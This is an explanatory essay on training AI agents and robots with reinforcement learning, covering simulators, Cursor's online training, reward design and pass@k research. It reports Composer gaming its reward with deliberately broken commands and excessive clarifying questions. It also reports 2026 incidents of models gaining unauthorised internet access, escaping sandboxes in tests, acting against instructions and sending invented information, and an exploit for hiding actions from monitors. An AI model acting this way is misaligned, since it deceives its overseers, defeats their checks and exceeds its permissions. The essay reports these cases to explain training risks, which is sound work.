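A developer can combine these methods in one pipeline. Demonstrations train the policy until it succeeds some of the time. The policy then practises many times in a physics simulator, which provides exact measurements for the reward and where failures break nothing. Attempts on the real robot provide data on how actual objects slip, bend and stick. A world model trained on those attempts provides further practice. The improved policy then runs on the robot again, and its new mistakes become data for the next round.

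Most projects use only some of these stages. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reconstructs real scenes as simulated worlds, refines policies there and tests them on a robot with dexterous hands. *WorldSample* (2026) trains on a real robot and adds experience generated by a world model. Its success rate averaged 82% across five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, a method that learns from real attempts and human corrections. On an insertion task, it reached 95% with half as many steps on the real robot. On the hardest task, its success rate was only 42%, though this was still higher than HIL-SERL's 10%.

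World models don't remove the need for physics simulators, because the recordings they learn from contain few rare events. If a cable snags once in 1,000 attempts, the 720 real attempts in *WoVR+* would have about an even chance of including no snags. A developer can add a snagged cable to a physics simulator, but only after thinking of it, and the simulated cable may not bend like a real one.

### Which physical jobs the evidence reaches

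The strongest results are for robots that repeat a task at a fixed workstation, with each attempt lasting from a few seconds to about ten minutes. The objects vary within a familiar range, anyone can see whether an attempt worked, and failures have minor consequences. Such tasks include folding laundry, making coffee, assembling boxes and plugging in cables.

Even these jobs may need some human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports the company's own figures for a laundry robot that ran on its own 92% of the time and a warehouse robot that packed 165 items an hour. If the laundry robot needs a person for the other 8%, one remote operator could look after 12 such robots, but only if no two needed help at once. In *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims that a single general model matches its specialised ones and can do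 some tasks that were not in its training data. The company opened a test version of its service to other robot developers in October 2026, which should make such claims easier to check.

The evidence is much weaker for repair and building work, where each site is different and a job can last for days. A plumber often works by touch behind a pipe, which is hard to simulate. A bad joint may not leak for months, so a person watching the attempt couldn't give the right reward.

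Care work is harder still. A 3% failure rate is acceptable for a robot that folds shirts, because someone can refold them, but not for one that lifts patients. A robot couldn't learn to lift patients through hundreds of real attempts, because some would fail, so most of its practice would have to be in simulation or on dummies. But soft contact and touch are the parts of physical work that simulators reproduce worst, and lifting a patient involves both. The patient's body is soft and shifts during the lift, and the robot would need to feel when its grip was hurting them.

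## Training on real use and real consequences

Training on real use bases the reward on what people do with work they need. For example, a programmer keeps or deletes the code an AI wrote, and a client signs the contract or goes elsewhere. When a robot practises folding shirts, by contrast, the judgement of whether each fold is good enough comes from an observer who doesn't need the shirts.

A simulation can only approximate real use and its consequences. *ResidencyRL* rewarded a judge's opinion instead of the patient's recovery, and simulated customers are more polite than real ones. Real use also includes conditions that nobody thought to model, such as a customer whose computer runs a ten-year-old version of a program.

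### The argument for an "era of experience"

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on *Reward is enough*, made the best-known case for learning this way in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They divide the recent history of AI into three eras, as TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* explains. In the first, programs such as AlphaGo learned in simulations. The second began with GPT-3 and relied on human data. They say the third began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after practising with software that checks proofs.

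They argue that the supply of human writing is limited, and that a model that imitates people has trouble going beyond what they know. An agent that learns from its own actions keeps producing new data, which become more advanced as the agent improves. VentureBeat quotes their prediction that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" used in today's systems.

Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn from long streams of events instead of short conversations, and to observe and act on the world directly rather than mainly through dialogue. They also expect rewards to come from what happens in the environment instead of from "human prejudgement", and agents to reason about their experience in terms that need not be human.

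The change in rewards matters most for Hubinger's question. When a judge marks a marketing plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't learn to write plans better than the judge can recognise, a limit that rewards based on sales figures don't impose.

However, AlphaProof is weak evidence for this part of the argument, because few real consequences can be learned from under the same conditions. A proof checker gives a result instantly and costs almost nothing to run, and the agent can attempt the same theorem any number of times.

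Someone also has to decide which consequences count, since high sales can come from deceiving customers. Silver and Sutton suggest that feedback from users could adjust how an agent combines different measurements. Training would then depend on human judgement again, though people would at least be judging results they had experienced.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal website, accepts that AI systems need contact with the world but objects that an account built around reward leaves out how people learn from one another through language. Suppose a client turns down an offer and explains that the delivery date was too late. A salesperson would then know what to change, but a reward of 0 doesn't include the reason, and a training algorithm might need hundreds of refusals to work out that the date was the problem. The agent could read the explanation, but it would need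 some way of learning on the job to remember it for the next client.

How much these objections matter depends on how often an agent acts and how soon it gets a result. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, works under nearly ideal conditions.

### How Cursor trains its autocomplete

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and a bad suggestion distracts the programmer only for a moment. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company uses programmers' responses to these suggestions to train the model.

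In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, then:

expected reward for showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

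Each request comes from a particular programmer at a particular moment, so Cursor can't run eight attempts at it and compare them. It uses a simpler rule, which follows from a result called the policy gradient theorem:

change in weights ∝ average of (reward × direction that makes the suggestion more probable)

Accepted suggestions become more likely and rejected ones less likely. The huge number of requests averages out the differences between programmers.

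The theorem holds only when the suggestions come from the model that the algorithm is about to change. After an update, the existing data come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to customers and collect new data before it can update the model again. In September 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers had previously accepted 30 out of every 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79. Nearly all the benefit came from the model making fewer suggestions that programmers would have rejected. This helps programmers concentrate, and the improvement depends on facts about them that a copy of their software wouldn't contain.

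### What Composer learned to exploit

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that these environments work very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore continues training Composer on interactions with real customers.

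In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from customers' interactions with the current version and converts the customers' responses into rewards. After updating the model, it runs tests to check that nothing important has become worse, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' requests. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to customers. Each round takes about five hours.

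Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 with real customers. Edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor published them without margins of error. But they reflect what customers did, and they added to whatever the model had already learned in simulation.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to send broken commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor originally discarded any attempt that included a malformed tool command. Suppose success earns 1 and failure loses 1. A model with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4 if it tries honestly, so it does better if the attempt is discarded. Tab withholds suggestions for the same reason, but Cursor intended that behaviour.

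The watercolour-painting project discarded attempts that failed when software timed out. Discarding failed attempts is safe only if the model can't cause the fault itself. Cursor solved its problem by counting broken commands as failures.

The second exploit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward from real customers depended on the edits it made, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good assistant does ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited how often Composer asked. If the reward had stayed the same, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. Training with simulated customers can cause the opposite problem, because an agent can learn to ask too few questions when their requests are overly clear.

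Jackson and colleagues argue that models are more likely to exploit rewards in real use, but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas customers who want their work done will complain. But customers can only complain about faults they notice. Most feedback on Composer arrives within an hour of an edit, and if a programmer keeps code without noticing that it contains a security hole, the edit would count as a success.

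### Laboratory results as a reward

A model can win over a customer more easily than it can influence the result of a physical experiment. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the plans of Periodic Labs, which wants to train an AI scientist using experimental results as the reward. The model would propose ideas and test them in increasingly accurate simulators, and the company would then test the most promising ones in physical experiments. For a new material, the reward might be a measured property such as its strength.

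Periodic Labs is building its own laboratory for this purpose. Published papers often disagree even when they measure the same thing, while a company that runs its own experiments knows exactly what went into each one. This account comes from outside analysts and describes a plan, so it doesn't yet show that the method produces a better scientist.

The main obstacle is cost. According to Kourabi and Patel, one biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, often days. A model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one scientific problem would cost $32,000, and 64 attempts at each of 1,000 problems would cost $32 million.

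Running fewer attempts saves money but makes it less likely that GRPO will have both passes and failures to compare, a problem that *Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) calls signal starvation. If each of n attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of getting both results is:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 5%, this is 96% for 64 attempts but only 34% for eight. The problem is less severe for experiments because they usually produce a measurement rather than a pass or fail. The algorithm can learn from a material that is slightly stronger than the last one, even if neither is strong enough to sell.

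For a single attempt, the formula gives exactly zero. Most dealings with other people allow only one attempt.

### Sixty-four negotiations, simulated and real

Suppose an agent sells software to small firms, and its developers want to know whether it should open with a discount or with questions about the client's business. Of every 100 clients, 50 will refuse and 10 will buy whatever the agent does, and the other 40 can be persuaded. Opening with a discount persuades a quarter of those 40, and opening with questions persuades half. Counting the 10 who would buy anyway, the agent sells to 20% of clients with the discount and 30% with the questions.

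In a simulator, the developers can run the same negotiation with one persuadable client 64 times, opening with a discount in half the runs and with questions in the other half. On average, the discount makes 8 sales and the questions make 16. The discount will make at least as many sales as the questions by luck about 2% of the time.

The developers can't repeat a real negotiation 64 times from the same starting point, because the client remembers the first one. They have to use 64 different clients, and no opening would sway most of them. The discount then averages 6.4 sales and the other opening 9.6, but the discount does at least as well about 22% of the time. Reducing this to 2% would take about 320 clients.

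Suppose also that a simulated negotiation takes half an hour, a real client takes three months to decide, and each sale earns £5,000. The firm loses 3.2 sales, or £16,000, by giving the 32 clients the worse opening.

| | 64 simulated negotiations | 64 real negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | One, reset each time | 64 different ones |
| Chance that the worse opening does at least as well | 2% | 22% |
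| Wait for results | Half an hour | Three months |
| Cost of failures | Computing time | £16,000 in lost profit |
| Time for 50 rounds of training | About a day | 12.5 years |

Fifty rounds would take Cursor about ten days. The sales firm could save time by starting each round before the last one finishes, but it would then be training on data from out-of-date versions of the agent. Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The firm could instead reward an early sign of success, such as the client agreeing to a second meeting, but an agent can get second meetings by promising things that the software doesn't do.

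The market will also change during those 12.5 years. If a fifth of what the agent has learned about its clients goes out of date each year, only about half will still be true after three years. Cursor's quick updates can keep up with such changes, which is one advantage of training on real use over training in a fixed simulation.

The simulator's better figures apply only to the simulated client. If real clients find the questions intrusive, more simulated runs will only make the developers more confident in the wrong opening. A sensible firm might use the simulator to reject hopeless approaches, then test the few that remain with real clients.

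Sometimes the owner of a real environment won't let agents in. Amazon has blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent from its site, and Kourabi and Patel expect other large platforms to restrict access too. Agents that do the shopping would let customers avoid Amazon's advertisements.

### The training pauses of 2026

A sales agent's failures mostly cost its own firm money. But in 2026, agents from the leading AI companies caused problems for outsiders, including the attack on Hugging Face, and the companies responded by restricting what their models could access. Fortune (2026) noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI named their reinforcement learning environments as one source of the problem.

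Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfigured test environment run by another company had left them connected to the internet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic then paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks and built a program to detect dangerous behaviour in them. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still paused, waiting for a manual review or a better detector.

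Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its environments for about a month that April, because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using in training, for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that models could hack.

Such faults can make a model less safe to train in the real world. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its actual environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its confined environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several models that Anthropic had released behaved as badly. These were only simulations, and Anthropic doesn't claim that reward hacking was the only cause of the summer's incidents. But the experiment suggests that careless grading in simulation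 can later prevent a developer from using real environments.

OpenAI also paused some work after the Hugging Face attack. In August, it said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped tool-use training for its most capable models.

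OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after this second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways to reach the live internet, which the company then closed.

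Training resumed under a new restriction. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI no longer lets its frontier models use the internet during training. This may not be enough. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

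In October, Anthropic similarly limited live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes some of the cases that led to this. One model submitted an online form despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent a police force a tip containing invented information, which the system marked as spam. Neither case did much harm, but such errors could add up in a training run, which repeats its tasks thousands of times.

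Cursor's approach is still possible under these restrictions, because a company can keep its training computers offline and send them records of what a released model did for customers. But the company can gather experience this way only with a model it already considers safe to release, and releasing a new version every five hours leaves little time for safety tests. While the restrictions last, the most capable unreleased models will have to learn about the web from copies and recordings.

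### Moving back and forth between simulation and use

Developers of software agents can get some of the benefits of both simulation and real use. They train an agent in simulation until it is good enough to release, then recreate its failures in real use as new simulated tasks. They train the next version on those tasks and release it to customers. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* presents an open-source version of the real-use stage, in which the model is updated using customers' decisions to accept or reject code, and released or held back based on a live comparison.

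An expense agent might file a Swiss hotel bill twice because the traveller uploaded both a photograph and a PDF. In real use, this happens once, to one employee. The developers can copy the two files into the simulated expense software, write the correct record, and let the agent attempt the report 64 times. They can then change the currency or the hotel to produce a hundred similar tasks, giving the agent thousands of practice attempts without sending any reports to the real accounts department.

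The rebuilt task contains the files but not the employee, so if the agent asks which document to use, somebody has to guess how she would have answered and whether the question would have annoyed her. Test scores can also miss how an agent's behaviour affects the person using it. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it worked on the model's communication style and on how much effort the model puts into each task, because these matter to customers even though existing benchmarks capture them poorly.

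Developers also can't rebuild failures that nobody reports. An employee will complain if the agent rejects her claim, but perhaps not if it pays her twice. Serious failures may be too rare to appear. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, Tab's 400 million daily requests will contain about 40,000 examples, but an agent that negotiates with 64 clients a month would show the fault only about once in 13 years.

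People also tend to give an agent jobs that it already does fairly well, so those jobs produce most of the data. A law firm that doesn't trust an agent to negotiate a merger won't generate records of the agent negotiating one. Training on real use can therefore make a fairly good agent very good, but it helps developers much less with new kinds of work, for which they still have to rely on simulation or on records of people doing the job.

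An agent trained mostly in simulations may not realise when its actions have real consequences. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, its models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing this. More realistic simulations could add to the confusion, because they would be harder for an agent to tell from reality. It may be safer to train agents to behave in every simulation as though the consequences were real.

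## Whether training can find the behaviour

An agent may never learn the job, even with a faithful simulation and a perfect grader. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the agent has already produced, so if the agent never files a correct expense report, there is no correct behaviour to strengthen.

### Why the agent must sometimes succeed

In the expense example, the algorithm calculated each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. The usual form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary:

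advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

When two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. When only one of 64 passes, the success has an advantage of +7.9 and each failure −0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a much larger advantage than a common one.

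If every attempt in a group gets the same score, their advantages are still zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls these zero-advantage groups. The hardest problems are the most likely to produce them, although the model has the most to learn from those problems.

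A group is usable if it contains at least one success and one failure. The earlier formula for the chance of this, 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives these results:

| Pass rate | Usable groups with 8 attempts | Usable groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% or 70% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, nearly three-quarters of 64-attempt groups are usable, but at 0.1% about 94% are wasted because they contain no success. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible, so one founder wanted proof that a person could solve it without seeing the answer.

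One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. Practice on the easier tasks can bring the 0% tasks within reach, and developers might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Eight attempts at such a task would still give a usable group 94% of the time, so developers would presumably drop it because the model learns more from harder tasks. Researchers use the term "curriculum" for a sequence of tasks that gets harder as the model improves.

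### Getting the first success

When a programming task has no easier version to train on first, developers can give partial credit for a program that passes only some of its tests. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers created a new programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in its training text. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and training with ordinary GRPO and a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

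Rewarding the share of tests passed got the model started, but it stalled after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of its programs passed every test. Partial credit can favour the wrong kind of program, such as one that accepts every robot and so passes every test in which acceptance is correct. Sun and colleagues therefore switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For roughly 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the model found the key strategy and was soon solving nearly every puzzle, so stopping the run at step 400 would have made the method look ineffective.

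A few worked examples can also get training started. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each problem.

GRPO then improved only one of the three models. That model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, so it may have succeeded only once in about 20,000 attempts. Those few successes were enough for GRPO to raise its success rate on the test problems to 48%. GRPO improved the other two only after they had been trained on 100 examples of combined operations, raising one from 6% to 45% and the other from 5% to 31%.

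Office work is much messier than rearranging digits, but it may present a similar problem. A model that can read invoices, convert currencies and fill in forms might still never combine those skills to close a company's monthly accounts correctly, and reinforcement learning alone wouldn't help until the model had succeeded at least once.

Cai and colleagues used worked examples to train models on competition mathematics. They sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to solve each one, up to 256. In each of three rounds, a teacher model supplied solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the student model could solve. The student was trained on these solutions and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Across five student models, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while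 ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

The missing ideas came from the teacher in this experiment, so the method needs someone who can already do the task. This requirement is easy to meet for most paid work, which people do every day and can demonstrate, but it is a serious limitation for research problems that nobody has solved.

### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

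Once a model succeeds occasionally, training usually makes it succeed more often. Researchers disagree about whether training can do more. They mostly argue over a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its expected pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

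pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56 ÷ 252, or 78%.

Training can make a model more reliable but able to solve fewer problems, which raises pass@1 and lowers pass@256. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving one problem and a 1% chance of solving another. Its pass@1 averages 15.5% and its pass@256 averages 96%. If training raises the first chance to 90% but reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

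Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Over 450 training steps, one model's pass@1 on its training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. Six training algorithms gave similar results.

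In another test, on 30 competition problems, the trained model solved 19 given many attempts, while the original model solved those 19 and four more. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's reasoning, which suggests it could easily have produced the same reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than before.

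Guessing is unlikely to explain these successes, although a model with hundreds of attempts will guess some answers. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Correct programming solutions are also unlikely to be guesses, because they have to pass a whole set of tests.

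ProRL (2025), an Nvidia project, challenged the conclusion by training a small model for much longer than usual on a wider range of tasks. GRPO runs often penalise the model for drifting too far from a saved copy of itself. ProRL periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing. ProRL reported that the model learned to solve some problems that the original could not, especially unfamiliar puzzles.

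*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of its co-authors had worked on ProRL. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of the model solved 48 that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved. Some of the gains seem real, because the first version kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle however many attempts the researchers allowed. Others disappeared with more attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, for example, ProRL's pass@1 was 96% and the original model's was 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

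A "never solved" problem may just need more attempts. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. More attempts during training should therefore uncover more solutions. If the pass rate is 0.1%, going from 16 attempts to 512 raises the chance of getting at least one correct solution to learn from from 1.6% to 40%, but it also takes 32 times as much work per problem. *BroRL* (2025) tested this by continuing to train a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. It reports that 512 attempts per problem increased the average mathematics score from 61.69 to 62.85, while continuing with 16 left it at 62.02. An improvement of about one point is small for 32 times as much work per problem.

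Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is close to 100%. Further training on the problem can barely raise this figure, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries on other problems. In their experiment, training beyond the fifth pass through the problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

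Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but even more became unsolvable, so the gains didn't show in the totals. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on the harder benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these problems, because it subtracts the group's average reward and every attempt had the same reward. Their algorithm gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, which made the observed mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers. The experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

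The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making small steps reliable can create the ability to do a large task. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It completes the whole job about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the job 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training works this way, improving sub-tasks the model can already solve so that it can produce solutions it couldn't before.

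*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found, in controlled experiments, that pass@128 showed real gains only when the tasks were difficult but not out of reach and pretraining had left room for improvement. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, describes a similar view as the current consensus.

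Even if Yue and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning would still be very useful for Hubinger's purposes. A company can't use an AI accountant that gets the books right once in 256 attempts, unless it has an easy way to tell which attempt was right. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% may turn an unusable model into a product. The limit matters for jobs in which pretrained models never succeed, where developers need partial credit, demonstrations or tasks that get harder gradually.

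### One reward for days of work

Long jobs make success rarer and each success harder to learn from. When an agent works for three days and gets a single score at the end, GRPO gives the same advantage to every word it wrote. Working out which decisions led to that score is called the credit assignment problem.

As a simple model, suppose a job has H independent decisions, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the final score is the number of good ones. The correlation between any one decision and the score is 1 ÷ √H. Distinguishing that correlation from chance, by the usual standard of two standard errors, takes about 4H attempts, or 80 for a job with 20 decisions and 8,000 for a job with 2,000. Each attempt at the longer job also takes 100 times as much work, so the total work is 10,000 times as great.

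Real training does better than this because the algorithm learns about all the decisions from the same attempts, and because decisions resemble one another. A model that learns to check a date at step 40 will probably also check one at step 900. But a pass-or-fail mark makes learning harder, because it contains less information than a count of good decisions.

Long attempts also slow training. If each one lasts eight hours, 1,000 successive updates take 333 days, even when all the attempts in a group run at once.

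One remedy is to reward individual steps. A second network can estimate the chance of success after each step, much as Physical Intelligence's network predicted how long its robot would take to finish. If an agent auditing a company finds two invoices that contradict each other, and the estimated chance of a successful audit rises from 40% to 55%, the agent earns a reward of 0.15 for that step. These rewards add up to the difference between the final result and the first estimate, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly doing and undoing the same work. A fixed point for every step that looks useful, which a judge gave in Echoverse, doesn't prevent this. Both methods need accurate estimates, and a network trained on few successful audits won't have learned to recognise a promising one.

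In a simulation, developers can also start the agent partway through a task. Cai and colleagues mention earlier work that began with the last part of a solution and moved the starting point backwards as the model improved. In the 20-step job with a 70% success rate per step, an agent that starts with three steps left will finish correctly 34% of the time, compared with 0.08% from the beginning. Qu suggests a related test: give the model the opening steps of a correct solution and measure how often it completes the rest. This could help developers find where the model starts to go wrong. Both methods require at least one correct solution and an environment that can return to a saved state, which rules out live negotiations and most work on real systems.

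### How much computing power each gain takes

In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much computing power reinforcement learning needs to improve a model's score on a mathematics competition. Giving the finished model 100 times as much computing power to answer questions, which lets it reason for longer, raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much computing power for training.

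Ord argues that the early gains were cheap only because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, an increase of about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord estimates that a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford.

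He attributes the high cost mainly to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and learn only that its answer was wrong. He estimates that pretraining provides more than 10,000 times as much feedback for the same amount of computing power.

The million-to-one figure is the weakest part of the analysis, because it multiplies several rough conversions between different kinds of computing. The more basic estimate rests on a few charts, mostly about one mathematics competition, and OpenAI left the numbers off an axis of the original. The estimate also reflects the methods of the time, and better environments could change the slope. With 64 attempts per task, for example, raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 2% by choosing different tasks gives about 12 times as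 many usable groups for the same number of attempts.

Models have also taken on much longer tasks since Ord wrote. METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 was 11.3 hours, even when it counted cheating as failure. Both figures are uncertain, and better pretraining and longer reasoning probably contributed to the increase, so it doesn't refute Ord's claim about reinforcement learning. But it is evidence against the idea that the credit assignment problem would stop progress at tasks of an hour or two. Jobs that last for weeks are still much longer than either estimate.

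Ord also found that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from letting the model think for longer, in one case about 30 times longer. This finding bears more directly on whether AI can do paid work, because somebody has to pay for the extra thinking every time the model does a job, whereas developers pay for training once.

### Rewarding an agent for learning

Good learning ability, another of Hubinger's test cases, would avoid many of these difficulties because the agent would need far less practice at each job. An environment can reward this ability if each training episode gives the agent several tries at an unfamiliar task and lets it keep its memory between them.

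Suppose every company's expense software accepts one of three codes for travel costs, and the right code varies from company to company. In each attempt, the agent files five reports at one company and gets 1 point for each report with the right code. An agent that always uses code A scores 1.67 on average. One that tries the codes in turn until a report is accepted, then keeps using that code, scores 4 on average. Training would favour the second agent, even though nobody wrote a reward for learning. But if every simulated company used code A, an agent that always chose A would score 5 in training and fail at any real company with a different code. The environment therefore has to vary enough that an agent scores higher by learning than by memorising answers.

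Researchers call this meta-learning. The network's weights stay fixed during an attempt, and what the agent learns is held in its memory.

DeepMind tested the idea on a large scale in XLand, a collection of 3D worlds generated by software. In 2021, it trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, which could then play many new games, including versions of hide-and-seek, without further training. AdA, its 2023 successor, focused on learning during a task. Its tasks had hidden rules about what happened when two objects touched, and the agent had several tries to work them out. AdA experimented, remembered the results, and solved new tasks in about as many tries as people needed.

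AdA's developers attributed its ability to learn to a large memory, an enormous variety of tasks, and a curriculum that kept choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. So a rich environment alone didn't make the agent a good learner, which fits Ngo's "hard paths" hypothesis better than his "easy paths" hypothesis. AdA's learning was also limited to objects in a simulated room and to a few minutes at a time.

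Language models already learn within a conversation. If an employee explains once that hotel bills go under code C, the model can apply the rule to the next ten reports. When the conversation ends, the lesson is lost unless the software saves it. Developers often have agents write notes for later use, which works for such rules. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging which late payments are worth chasing.

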